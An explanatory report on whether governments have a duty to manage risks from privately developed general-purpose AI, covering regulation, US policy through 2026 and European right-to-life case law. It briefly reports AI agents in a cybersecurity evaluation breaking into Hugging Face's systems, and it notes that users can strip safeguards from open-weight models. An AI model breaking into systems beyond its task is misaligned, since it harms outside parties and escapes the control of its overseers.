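# Government Responsibility for Risks from Privately Developed General-Purpose AI

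## General-purpose AI as a privately made hazard

General-purpose AI is software that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into their products. One model may draft a contract, write a computer program, summarise a medical paper and book a flight. A few private companies make the leading models. Governments do not own these models, but the public bears part of the risk if a model fails or someone misuses it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said in 2025 that he saw a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Lawyers, philosophers and regulators disagree about whether governments have a duty to manage the risk or are free to choose. Much of the disagreement depends on how firms make and release the models, and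 on how much of that process a state can see.

### What the models are and who makes them

A model is essentially a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, computers adjust these numbers until the model is good at predicting a large body of text, images and code. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. Developers do not program its abilities by hand, so they find out what it can do largely by testing it, much as chemists do with a new compound. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for advanced AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) point out that a model may have capabilities that even its makers do not know about at first.

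Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because the group changes every few months, it is hard to define in law, and lawmakers have mostly relied on the amount of computation used in training or its cost. Such thresholds go out of date quickly. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train; the governor vetoed it. A few months later, as Winter and Bullock recount, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of the day, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying model. That figure excludes earlier research, so it understates what DeepSeek paid, but the bill's cost threshold would probably still have missed the model. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, nonetheless uses a fixed threshold, covering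 only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

In May 2026, Tom's Hardware counted five major American frontier developers: Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI, and Anthropic (*Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). Meta also builds large models, and DeepSeek is one of several Chinese competitors.

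### Four stages, four different holds

A state can try to regulate a model at any of several stages, and its hold on the model differs at each.

Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, which makes it the easiest stage for outsiders to observe. A government can count chips, ask for notice of big training runs and require the firm to guard the weights against theft. It cannot judge the finished model until training ends.

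Next, staff test the model and use it inside the company. According to Winter and Bullock, engineers at some frontier firms have reported that current models write a significant majority of the code for their successors. Many models now run as agents, with software that lets them take a long series of actions, such as running programs or logging in to websites, without a person approving each one. Harm can therefore begin before any customer has used the product, and a rule that applies only from the day of sale would come too late to prevent it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined one case in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026). In July 2026, agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

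Most firms then offer the model through an interface. The weights stay on the firm's servers, and customers send requests and receive answers. The firm can refuse a request, keep logs, close an account, correct a fault or withdraw the model, and a government with the right legal powers can order it to do any of these things.

Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over it. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Users can remove the developer's safeguards with a little further training, and the developer can neither monitor what they do nor recall the copies. Regulators can therefore act effectively only before publication. Theft of a closed model's weights has much the same effect without anyone having decided to release them, so the security of weights is a public concern long before release.

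### Dual use and diffuse risk

A dual-use technology is one that people can use for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Searching software for security flaws is one example. Winter and Bullock cite reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. A hospital's technicians can use a list of these flaws to repair their systems, and an extortionist can use the same list to break into them.

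Diffuse risk comes from many developers, copies and users, so controlling one source does not remove it. If one company stops its model from writing fraudulent letters, a fraudster can switch to a competitor's model or run an open-weight model at home and still send the letters.

*Governing General Purpose AI*, a policy brief that the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung published before the EU had settled its AI Act, lists ways people can misuse a model without building one. They can pick a model with weak safeguards, get around good safeguards, take an open-source model, or use a leaked or stolen one. Only some of these routes involve a company that a government can instruct.

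### The harms at issue

Misuse is the harm that policymakers discuss most. In cybercrime, models can make fraud more convincing and help to write malicious software. In biology, the concern in the German brief is that models make critical knowledge easier to obtain and so lower the barrier to producing a weapon. The evidence is stronger for cybercrime, because criminals already depend on software and a better tool for finding flaws helps them directly. The biological case rests on a plausible mechanism, and its strength depends on how much laboratory skill an attacker would still lack.

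An AI system can also cause harm by exceeding its authority without being asked to. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung said in its brief that no method existed to ensure that general-purpose models behave as their developers intend. The problem has persisted as models have become more capable. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that favours compulsory audits, told Associated Press in December 2026 that it was "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing." Her organisation has a stake in that conclusion, but the break-in at Hugging Face also supports it.

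The other concern is infrastructure. Hundreds of millions of people were already using general-purpose models when the German brief appeared, and the brief predicted that thousands of applications in health care, education, finance and other sectors would rely on a handful of them. An application often inherits the faults of its underlying model, so one defect can appear in many applications at once. Hospitals, banks and utilities are exposed even if they use no AI, since attackers may use it against them. The harm from a shared failure would depend on how far operators have handed real decisions to the models, which few outsiders know.

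### Why governments start from behind

States developed nuclear technology. During the Second World War, the United States government ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first reactors and bombs, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union also began with state programmes. After the war, Congress kept fissile material and its production under public ownership, and it first allowed private companies to run power reactors, under licence, in 1954. By then the American government had been running its own reactors for twelve years.

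Private firms built the frontier AI models before officials became involved, the reverse of what happened with nuclear technology. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, observes that nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread easily once someone releases the weights, and he doubts that treaties modelled on arms control could keep pace. Training a model does, however, require a scarce physical input, advanced chips. The US Commerce Department licenses the export of these chips to China but has no comparable licence for training a model on chips in the United States.

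Most obviously, governments lack ownership. Companies own the weights and most of the data centres, and they employ the people who understand them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has argued that the US government will eventually take over the work in a state project modelled on the Manhattan Project, perhaps from 2027 or 2028. Winter and Bullock are less certain, but they think any such project would go badly if officials began preparing only when the emergency arrived.

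Governments also lack knowledge, because officials depend on developers to show them unreleased models. Developers often cooperate. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that they frequently give government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that the testers can see what the models can do. Governments are short of staff too. Winter and Bullock estimate that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, and politics can undo the recruiting. In the spring of 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, led the US government's testing centre for only four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic.

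Winter and Bullock judge that a company could probably have legally released a model as capable as Mythos Preview to the public without warning anyone. They want governments to collect information and build expertise now and to hold back on heavier rules. Even so, they reject the view that the market alone can handle a technology with military uses on this scale, and ask who would defend a free market in nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose because, as they concede, nuclear weapons exist while the most transformative AI is still only a possibility. It supports some role for government but does not show what that role should be.

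Governments' lack of powers and knowledge is also partly a choice. The United States began collecting information from developers and then stopped.

### The state's role from 2023 to December 2026

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and that year his administration set up the AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department to test frontier models. Britain founded its own institute at about the same time. Under the order, the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies that build the most advanced systems to report their safety test results and how they protect their model weights. Winter and Bullock estimated that this would mean about five companies sending one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president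 direct industry for national defence.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the department later abandoned the rule. On 23 January he ordered agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* (2026). The administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, though its testing work stayed largely the same. Some states, including California and New York, passed their own laws on frontier developers. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and in December Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

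The administration moved back towards oversight in 2026, but only on a voluntary basis. By May, all five developers counted by Tom's Hardware had agreed to let the centre test models before release. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments, although no statute made it permanent. Later that month, the White House cancelled the signing of an order on frontier models at the last moment, after what *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes as an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others. Trump signed a very similar text on 2 June. It invites developers of models with advanced hacking abilities to give the government up to 30 days' access before release (National Law Review, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it rules out any compulsory licence or preclearance. Officials finished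 the testing framework in August, weeks after rogue agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). The White House had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on internal controls and outside audits. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, stresses that the accord is voluntary but adds that such promises can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for firms that did not sign. Trump then put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, as Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported.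 According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents. The testing centre, by now renamed again to include "Super Intelligence", is nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but in November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried a report that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

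The accord gained deadlines on 3 December 2026, when US officials met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to have an internal safety team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance, also by 31 January.

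Congress has not agreed on a federal AI law, and lawmakers still disagree about whether federal rules should override those of the states. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to leave stricter state laws in force and expand the reporting of safety incidents. Other proposals would require continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, or a means of shutting a system down after a breach. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress "has an obligation to pass laws to protect our nation."

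## What it means for a government to have a duty

People use the word "duty" for several relations between a government and its public, and an argument that establishes one may not establish the others. When Senator Warren said that Congress had an obligation to pass AI laws, she meant that voters may hold the failure to pass them against her colleagues, and perhaps that the failure is wrong whatever voters think. She did not mean that a judge could order Congress to act, since no American court can compel it to legislate.

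### Powers and duties

A power allows an official to act, and a duty requires the official to act. A government can have either without the other. The Defense Production Act gives the US president broad powers over industry, but it does not oblige him to use them on AI developers. British ministers have accepted a responsibility without having all the legal means to carry it out. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Twelve days earlier, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had listed the gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers to examine a model and of the power to stop one.

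Duties differ in whom the government owes them to, and in who can complain when it fails.

| Kind of duty | To whom the government owes it | Who can complain | What a complaint can achieve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral | Everyone its choices put at risk, arguably including foreigners and future people | Anyone | Criticism |
| Political | The people it governs | Voters, opposition parties, parliamentary committees | Awkward questions, resignations, a lost election |
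| Enforceable in court | Those to whom the law gives a right or standing to sue | Those people only | An order to act or to decide again, sometimes compensation |

A statute can also impose a duty that nobody has standing to enforce. In practice that is a political duty with better wording.

Courts sometimes find that a law that appears only to grant a power also imposes a duty. In the classic test, set out in 1880, the British lord chancellor, Lord Cairns, held that something in the nature of the act, its purpose, its conditions or the people it benefits may "couple the power with a duty". The person who demands action has to show that it does. An American court quoted him in *Buell v. City of Toppenish*, a dispute over municipal bonds, and found that the bondholders had no right and that there was therefore no duty. The US Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Supervisors v. United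 States* (1867). A statute said that county supervisors "may, if deemed advisable" levy a tax to pay the county's debts, and the court rejected their claim that this wording left them free to do nothing.

The county's creditors were owed a specific debt that a specific tax would pay. People worried about AI are asking for something much vaguer, on behalf of everyone, so a court would probably not turn a discretionary power over AI models into a duty. Even when officials have broken the law, judges normally cancel the decision and tell them to decide again. They order a particular outcome only in the rare case where the law allows just one. Human rights courts go further and require states to take steps to protect life, under what are called positive obligations.

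### Conduct and result

A duty of result requires a government to achieve a specified outcome. Britain's Climate Change Act, for example, obliges a minister to ensure that net emissions in 2050 are at least 100 per cent below their 1990 level. A duty of conduct requires reasonable effort, such as inspecting factories or investigating accidents, and a government can fulfil it even if an accident happens. Private law makes a similar distinction. Someone who injures a neighbour despite taking all reasonable care has not breached a duty under the law of negligence, but would have to pay damages under strict liability.

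Under a duty of result, a complainant need only prove the bad outcome, while under a duty of conduct she must show what a reasonable government would have done and that this one did not do it. But a duty of conduct lets her complain before any disaster, because a ministry that never inspects its reactors is at fault even in the years when they run safely. This matters for AI because the worst outcomes that people fear have not happened, and a duty that applied only after a catastrophe would come too late to be useful.

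Burnham's four "guardrails" mix duties of conduct with duties of result. He wants developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check how they manage risk, and a parliament can require that conduct by law. He also wants AI to do "what we want", with humans always in control. No government can guarantee that result while developers lack a reliable way to make models behave as intended. Nor can it promise that nobody will misuse a copied model. A government can achieve some results, such as keeping usable backups of its own payment records, but for diffuse risks its duty has to be mostly one of conduct, and some risk will remain.

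### The moral argument

There are several ways to argue that a government has a moral duty to manage private hazards. The most useful one here has four premises:

1. The state forbids people to protect themselves by force.
2. Individuals cannot detect the hazard, or cannot avoid it.
3. The firms that create the hazard do not bear its full cost.
4. The state can reduce the hazard at an acceptable cost.

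The state therefore ought to reduce the risk. The ban on force explains why this duty falls on the state and not on, say, a charity. If individuals could protect themselves, or if firms paid for all the damage they caused, the state would have much less to do. If the state could do nothing useful, it would be odd to blame it for not acting.

### The ban on private force

A resident who thinks a data centre is dangerous may not cut its power cables, and a company attacked by a rogue agent generally may not break into the attacker's servers in return. The principle is familiar in criminal justice. *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* (Lee, 2011) describes the state as the only legitimate punisher, which bars private people from taking the law into their own hands. The state's exclusive position brings responsibilities.

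One could object that the ban on private force takes away very little. Hardly anyone would have stormed a data centre, and doing so would have been a poor way to reduce the risk. People keep every peaceful means of protection, such as refusing the product, suing, buying insurance and campaigning. Libertarians add that the ban justifies only police and courts. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends a minimal state that protects people against force, theft and fraud, and enforces contracts.

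But some of those peaceful means depend on the state. A lawsuit needs a court and a rule that makes the developer answerable, and the Commons committee counted liability and redress among the gaps in British law. Nozick thought that an agency that stops people from using unreliable methods to enforce their own rights has to compensate them, and that it could do so by protecting them. So even on fairly libertarian assumptions, the ban on force supports a claim to some protection, though it does not establish how much.

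### What individuals can detect and avoid

In late November 2026 a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline. Burnham said the attackers, whom the authorities had not yet identified, had used AI tools, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A pensioner could not have inspected the attackers' model or the department's software, or moved her pension to another ministry.

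People avoid many hazards that they cannot detect themselves. Few can test a kettle for electrical faults, so they rely on brands, certifiers, insurers and consumer magazines. Private evaluators might protect customers of AI models quite well in the same way, provided that developers give them access. They would do little for the pensioner, who may never have used an AI model and so has no purchase to withhold. The premise is therefore much stronger for harm to third parties than for harm to users.

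### Costs that fall on other people

When a factory pollutes the air, its neighbours bear part of the cost of making its products. Economists call such a cost an externality. A developer that releases a model too early is in a similar position if fraud victims and hospitals bear the losses.

Developers bear some of the cost of harm, as they can lose customers, staff and lawsuits. But a firm cannot pay out more than it owns, so the largest possible losses have little effect on its decisions. Competition also discourages caution, because a firm that takes expensive precautions alone may fall behind. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed principles for AI legislation in November 2026, including risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators. His proposal is consistent with this concern about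 competition, since a law would bind his rivals too. It could also reflect commercial self-interest, because a large company can afford audits more easily than a start-up can.

A harder objection is that criminals who misuse the product cause much of the harm, and a firm should not have to pay for what they do. The usual reply is that a firm shares responsibility for foreseeable misuse it could have prevented at little expense, though people disagree about how much.

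Developers are also not paid for some of the benefits their models produce. If a model helps a volunteer repair software that millions use, the developer collects almost none of the value. These benefits weaken the case for simply making AI more expensive, but they do not settle what a state owes to the people who suffer the losses, who may not be the people who gain.

### Whether the state can help at an acceptable cost

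Most of the practical disagreement concerns the last premise. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that it holds for the more ambitious kinds of control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they made reducing uncertainty and building resilience their main policy goals, and argued that drastic interventions aimed at superintelligent AI would make matters worse.

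*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) describes an intervention as more "extraordinary" the more it restricts activity because of anticipated harms, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. The paper does not rule out such measures, but it calls for a stronger justification for each step in that direction.

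Their main evidence is the effort that nuclear non-proliferation took, including a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Like Makrehchi, Kapoor and Narayanan think that AI lacks the physical bottleneck that made controls on bombs partly workable, and they estimate that freely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To gain more time than that, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then perhaps access to closed ones. They suggest that it put its effort into defence instead. In cybersecurity, that means testing the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying experts to report flaws. In biology, it means screening orders for synthetic biological material and tracking dangerous substances. These measures help no matter whose model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none.

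The response to early computer worms is a good historical precedent. When worms first spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites. Defenders responded with better browsers, automated testing and faster repairs, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful and that government help with security might plausibly have reduced the damage.

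Critics have criticized the label "normal technology" more than the policy. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI could arrive gradually and still be unlike earlier technologies, though its author thinks the policy conclusions may be correct. A reviewer for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review each other's work, points out that the argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

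The essays are a better argument against state control of AI models than against the government's duty itself. Resilience needs legislation, money, early warnings and coordination between agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan want the government to provide them. They also consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time. Whether the state should also control the models remains in dispute, and the answer depends heavily on how long a delay control would create. The case for control is weak if the delay is two months, but would be much stronger if it were two years.

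A government's ability to help also depends on its own earlier choices. The American testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. It would be strange if a state could escape a duty by declining to fund the office that would carry it out.

### The fear that the state will misuse its powers

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about government power. They fear that each new dual-use technology will bring a new set of controls, few of which will ever go away. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any information online about making bombs. Congress eventually passed a much narrower version. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed building in a way for officials to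 read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Encryption now protects online banking. They also cite the recent designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

The history supports caution, though courts and later administrations reversed the encryption rules. Lee holds that a government owes its people both protection and respect for the limits on its power. These duties can conflict, and neither cancels the other. On this view, a government that managed AI by decree would fulfil its duty to protect people while failing to respect the limits on its power. A statute with defined powers, published reasons and appeal to a court would go some way towards satisfying both duties, though it would not reassure someone who thinks that even lawful powers tend to grow.

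A strict libertarian would reject this weighing because she thinks the government may not trade a developer's right to liberty for a reduction in someone else's risk. But she also has to say what rights people have when others endanger them without their consent. Nozick allowed bans on some risky acts if those who benefited from the ban compensated those it disadvantaged. A libertarian who follows him could accept a ban on releasing a dangerous model if the developer were compensated.

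### Acting and failing to act

A minister might accept all four premises and still deny that she has done anything wrong. She could argue that the hacker carried out the attack, the firm built the model, and the government merely stayed out of it.

In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) argued that if executions deter enough murders, a state that refuses to execute is responsible for the murders that follow. They started from a study estimating that each execution prevents eighteen murders, but other scholars have strongly disputed the evidence for deterrence. Their more general point, which matters for AI, is that a government always chooses among policies for regulating other people, and leaving an old law in place is one of the choices. For example, if a homeowner sues a factory over its smoke and the court rules for the factory, the court has given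 the factory a right to pollute.

Sunstein and Vermeule also consider the reasons for excusing individuals who fail to help. People who do harm usually show a worse character than people who merely stand by. A general duty to help strangers would take over private life, and nobody could keep track of everyone's omissions. These reasons apply poorly to officials. A regulator loses no personal liberty when citizens ask her to enforce the Clean Air Act. American courts do generally refuse to hold the government liable for failing to prevent private violence, but Sunstein and Vermeule attribute this largely to the limited capacity of judges, and they think the failure can still be criticized on moral grounds.

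In *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* (2005), Carol Steiker of Harvard Law School does not dispute the general premise about government. She objects to extending it from civil regulation to punishment, because an execution is a purposeful killing and can be unjust in ways that a regulation cannot. Eric Blumenson's *Killing in Good Conscience* similarly objects that the same logic would excuse other injustices by the state. Both criticisms matter much less for AI, where the question is usually whether to inspect or license a product.

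Lee agrees that the state cannot avoid acting, but he thinks the distinction between doing harm and allowing it survives. Following the philosopher Philippa Foot, he holds that it matters whether we start the sequence of events that leads to a death or allow it to continue. He doubts that this distinction excuses a government, however, because it matters much less between a protector and the person she is supposed to protect, such as a parent and a child.

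His other objection has more bearing on AI. Congress repealed the federal speed limits in 1995, and one study attributed 12,545 road deaths over the following decade to the repeal. If every death that a policy fails to prevent counts as a killing by the state, the government killed those people, and it would be morally required to set an absurdly low speed limit. But Sunstein and Vermeule say that rejecting the distinction "only begins the analysis". A government that builds a highway knows that some workers will die, and may still be right to build it. Under their argument, the minister cannot excuse herself by saying that she did nothing, but whether she should have acted differently still depends on the costs and benefits, and so on the fourth premise.

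### Three versions of a dam

Suppose a private company owns a dam above a town. The residents are not allowed to open the sluices by force, they cannot judge the state of the concrete, and few of them can afford to move. If the dam fails, the damage will far exceed the company's assets. An engineer could inspect it every year for a small fraction of what the town is worth. All four premises hold here, and few people would dispute that the government should send the engineer. If she does her job well and a freak storm still breaks the dam, the government has met a duty of conduct.

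Now suppose there are fifty dams in the hills, each with a different owner. The residents are no safer from any one dam, and after a flood they have a harder time working out whom to sue. But the premise that the state can reduce the hazard at an acceptable cost is weaker. If each dam has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5 per cent. Making one dam perfectly safe lowers this only to 38.9 per cent. Halving the risk at every dam lowers it to about 22 per cent, but that takes fifty inspections and a rule that binds all the owners. This is expensive but feasible, because dams are large and stay where they are.

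In the last version, anyone can copy the dam for free, and it also waters the fields. The state is much less able to help without imposing an unacceptable burden, because inspectors would have to watch every stream, and every dam they removed would leave somebody without a harvest. The premise about unpaid costs weakens too. The company that designed the dam earns nothing from the copies, many of the people at risk also get free water, and after a flood there may be no solvent owner to charge. The claim that people cannot avoid the hazard holds only in part, since farmers who build their own dams have chosen some of the risk, though their neighbours downstream have not. The ban on force is as strict as before.

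The government can still examine the design before the first copy leaves the company, which may be its only chance to control the dam itself. It can also build embankments, install sirens and move the hospital to higher ground. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend something close to this. Their essay uses the same image, but in their version the dam is the policy of restricting access to AI, and the flood will be worse if nobody has prepared for the dam to break.

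A closed model offered by one of a few firms falls somewhere between the single dam and the fifty. An open-weight model is much more like the dam that anyone can copy. The comparison leaves out saboteurs, who matter a great deal for AI, and the fact that the same model can help find weaknesses.

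## Duties to protect life in constitutional and human rights law

Countries differ on whether people living below a neglected dam could persuade a court that their government has a duty to inspect it. Under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among 46 states, the law must protect everyone's right to life. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has interpreted this to impose positive obligations, or duties to act, which include protecting people from private parties. Germany's constitutional court found a similar duty in the German constitution, and South African courts award damages when officials neglect such a duty. American courts generally hold that the federal Constitution contains no such duty.

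*Risk Regulation and the European Convention on Human Rights* (2017) points out that human rights law also regulates risk, from both human activities and natural events. Lawyers tend to associate European risk regulation with the EU's internal market rules.

### Osman and the threatened family

In 1987 Paget-Lewis, a teacher at a London school, became fixated on a pupil named Ahmet Osman. He photographed the boy, gave him presents and adopted his name. Someone also repeatedly vandalised the Osmans' home. Paget-Lewis disappeared that December before the police could arrest him, and in March 1988 he shot and wounded Ahmet and killed his father. English law largely shielded the police from negligence suits, so the family took their case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

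In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the court accepted that Article 2 can require the police to protect a particular person from a criminal. The applicants had to show that the police knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate" risk to the life of identified people and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers to avert it. Including what the police ought to have known, or constructive knowledge, prevents officials from benefiting from their own inattention. But the court said the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on authorities, who have limited resources and cannot predict everything that people will do.

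The British government had argued that only gross negligence or wilful disregard should count as a breach of the duty. The court rejected that standard, but the family still lost. A psychiatrist had examined Paget-Lewis three times without finding any mental illness, no evidence linked him to the vandalism, and the police had to respect the presumption of innocence. The judges could not identify a moment when the police should have realised that he was likely to kill.

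### The rubbish tip at Ümraniye

The leading case on hazardous activities is the European Court of Human Rights' *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). From the early 1970s, Istanbul's councils dumped household waste on a slope in the district of Ümraniye. Poor families built houses below the tip without permission, some only fifty metres away. On 7 May 1991 a committee of experts reported that the tip broke the waste regulations and had no means of preventing a methane explosion. Within weeks the report had reached the four councils that used the tip, the governor and the prime minister's environment office.

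The environment office told the councils to fix the problems. Three councils applied to have the report set aside but never filed their arguments. When Ümraniye's mayor asked a court in August 1992 to close the tip, Istanbul City Council opposed him. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded and the waste slid onto the houses, killing thirty-nine people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. A criminal court later gave two mayors suspended fines worth less than ten euros each.

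In Öneryıldız v. Turkey (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life, even though no official had intended any harm. The Court said that a state must first have a legal and administrative framework that deters threats to life. For dangerous activities, the rules must cover licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision, and must require those concerned to take practical safety measures. Officials also need procedures for finding faults and errors, and the public has a right to information about the danger.

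Turkey argued that the risk was not immediate. The court disagreed, because the danger had existed long before the 1991 report and had grown while the tip stayed open. A risk can therefore be immediate for years before anyone dies. The authorities also knew, or should have known, about the danger of methane, because it was familiar enough for Turkey to have regulations on it.

Turkey's argument about burden was stronger. Moving a rubbish tip and rehousing thousands of people takes years, and the court accepted that it should not choose Istanbul's housing policy. But a gas-extraction system would have cost much less and might have prevented the explosion. The state could not excuse itself by blaming the residents, because it had repeatedly granted amnesties for illegal houses and collected council tax from their occupants. Warning the residents would not have been enough on its own.

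The tip was public, and the court gave weight to the fact that the authorities had set it up themselves. But it said that the duty applies to any activity, "whether public or not", in which life may be at stake, and it has applied similar reasoning in cases involving private firms. In *Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013), diving companies in the North Sea had treated their decompression tables as business secrets. The court found that Norway had violated the divers' right to private life by failing to ensure that they received the information they needed to judge the risk.

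### Risks to a whole population

Earlier cases concerned a threat to one family, the Osmans, and a tip that threatened one neighbourhood. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the court had to decide what a duty to protect could mean for climate change, which affects everyone. The applicants, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four of its members, said that weak climate policy left them exposed to dangerous heatwaves.

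The court decided the case under Article 8, the right to private and family life, but also explained how Article 2 would apply. The risk to life would have to be serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and have some proximity both in time and to the applicant. This is a much looser reading of "real and immediate" than the one in *Osman*.

Switzerland pointed out that its emissions are a tiny part of the world's. The judges replied that the applicants did not have to prove that Swiss action would have prevented the harm. It was enough that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm. A government has wide freedom in choosing how to reduce emissions, but much less in deciding whether to reduce them. Switzerland had breached its duty because it had not set a national carbon budget or an equivalent limit and had missed its earlier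 target.

The four women could not sue as individuals because they did not meet the court's test of intense exposure and a pressing need for individual protection. The court did allow the association to sue on behalf of people affected by climate change. Without that exception, perhaps no one could have brought a case about a risk shared by millions.

### Many polluters and uncertain science

For decades, criminal groups, companies and ordinary citizens dumped, buried and burned waste in part of Campania, the region around Naples. About 2.9 million people live in the ninety affected municipalities. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Italy had violated Article 2. *A Landmark Judgment* (Sommardal, 2025) contrasts this case, in which private parties did the damage, with the court's earlier cases on waste in Campania, which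 concerned failures in public waste collection.

A parliamentary inquiry found in 1996 that the Italian authorities had known about the dumping since at least 1988, although investigations began only in 1993. In 1997 an informer described large-scale burial of hazardous waste, and the state kept his statements secret until 2013. Another inquiry described the deterrent effect of the criminal law as "practically non-existent". Investigators found about 980 illegal tips in two provinces between 2000 and 2002. Closing any one of them would have left hundreds of others, and they had no single owner whom Italy could inspect.

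Cancer death rates were high in parts of the area, but researchers could not say which dump had caused which illness, or whether pollution had caused any particular person's illness. The court held that this uncertainty did not remove the duty to protect, because the general danger was serious and the authorities had long known of it. Italy's duty included finding out how great the danger was. Heri (2025), a legal scholar writing on the blog *Strasbourg Observers*, describes this as a risk-based approach to causation, combined with a duty of due diligence.

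The court found that the Italian authorities had not responded in a systematic, coordinated way or with the diligence that the situation required, though it did not expect them to have stopped all the dumping. It gave Italy until 30 April 2027, two years after the judgment became final, to adopt a comprehensive strategy and set up an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform.

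But the court refused to hear the associations that had joined the case, saying that the *KlimaSeniorinnen* rule on standing applied only to climate change. It also rejected applicants who had not shown that they or their relatives lived in the affected area.

| Case | Knowledge | Immediacy | Limit on the burden | Regulatory framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Osman* (1998) | Police knew or ought to have known | Real and immediate risk to identified people | Reasonable steps within existing powers | Criminal law and a police force to enforce it |
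| *Öneryıldız* (2004) | Expert report, plus rules already covering the danger | Danger already present and growing, for people living nearby | Affordable safety measures, with policy choices left to the state | Compulsory rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024) | Established climate science | Serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat | Wide choice of means, little choice over the aim | Binding targets, a timetable and compliance with them |
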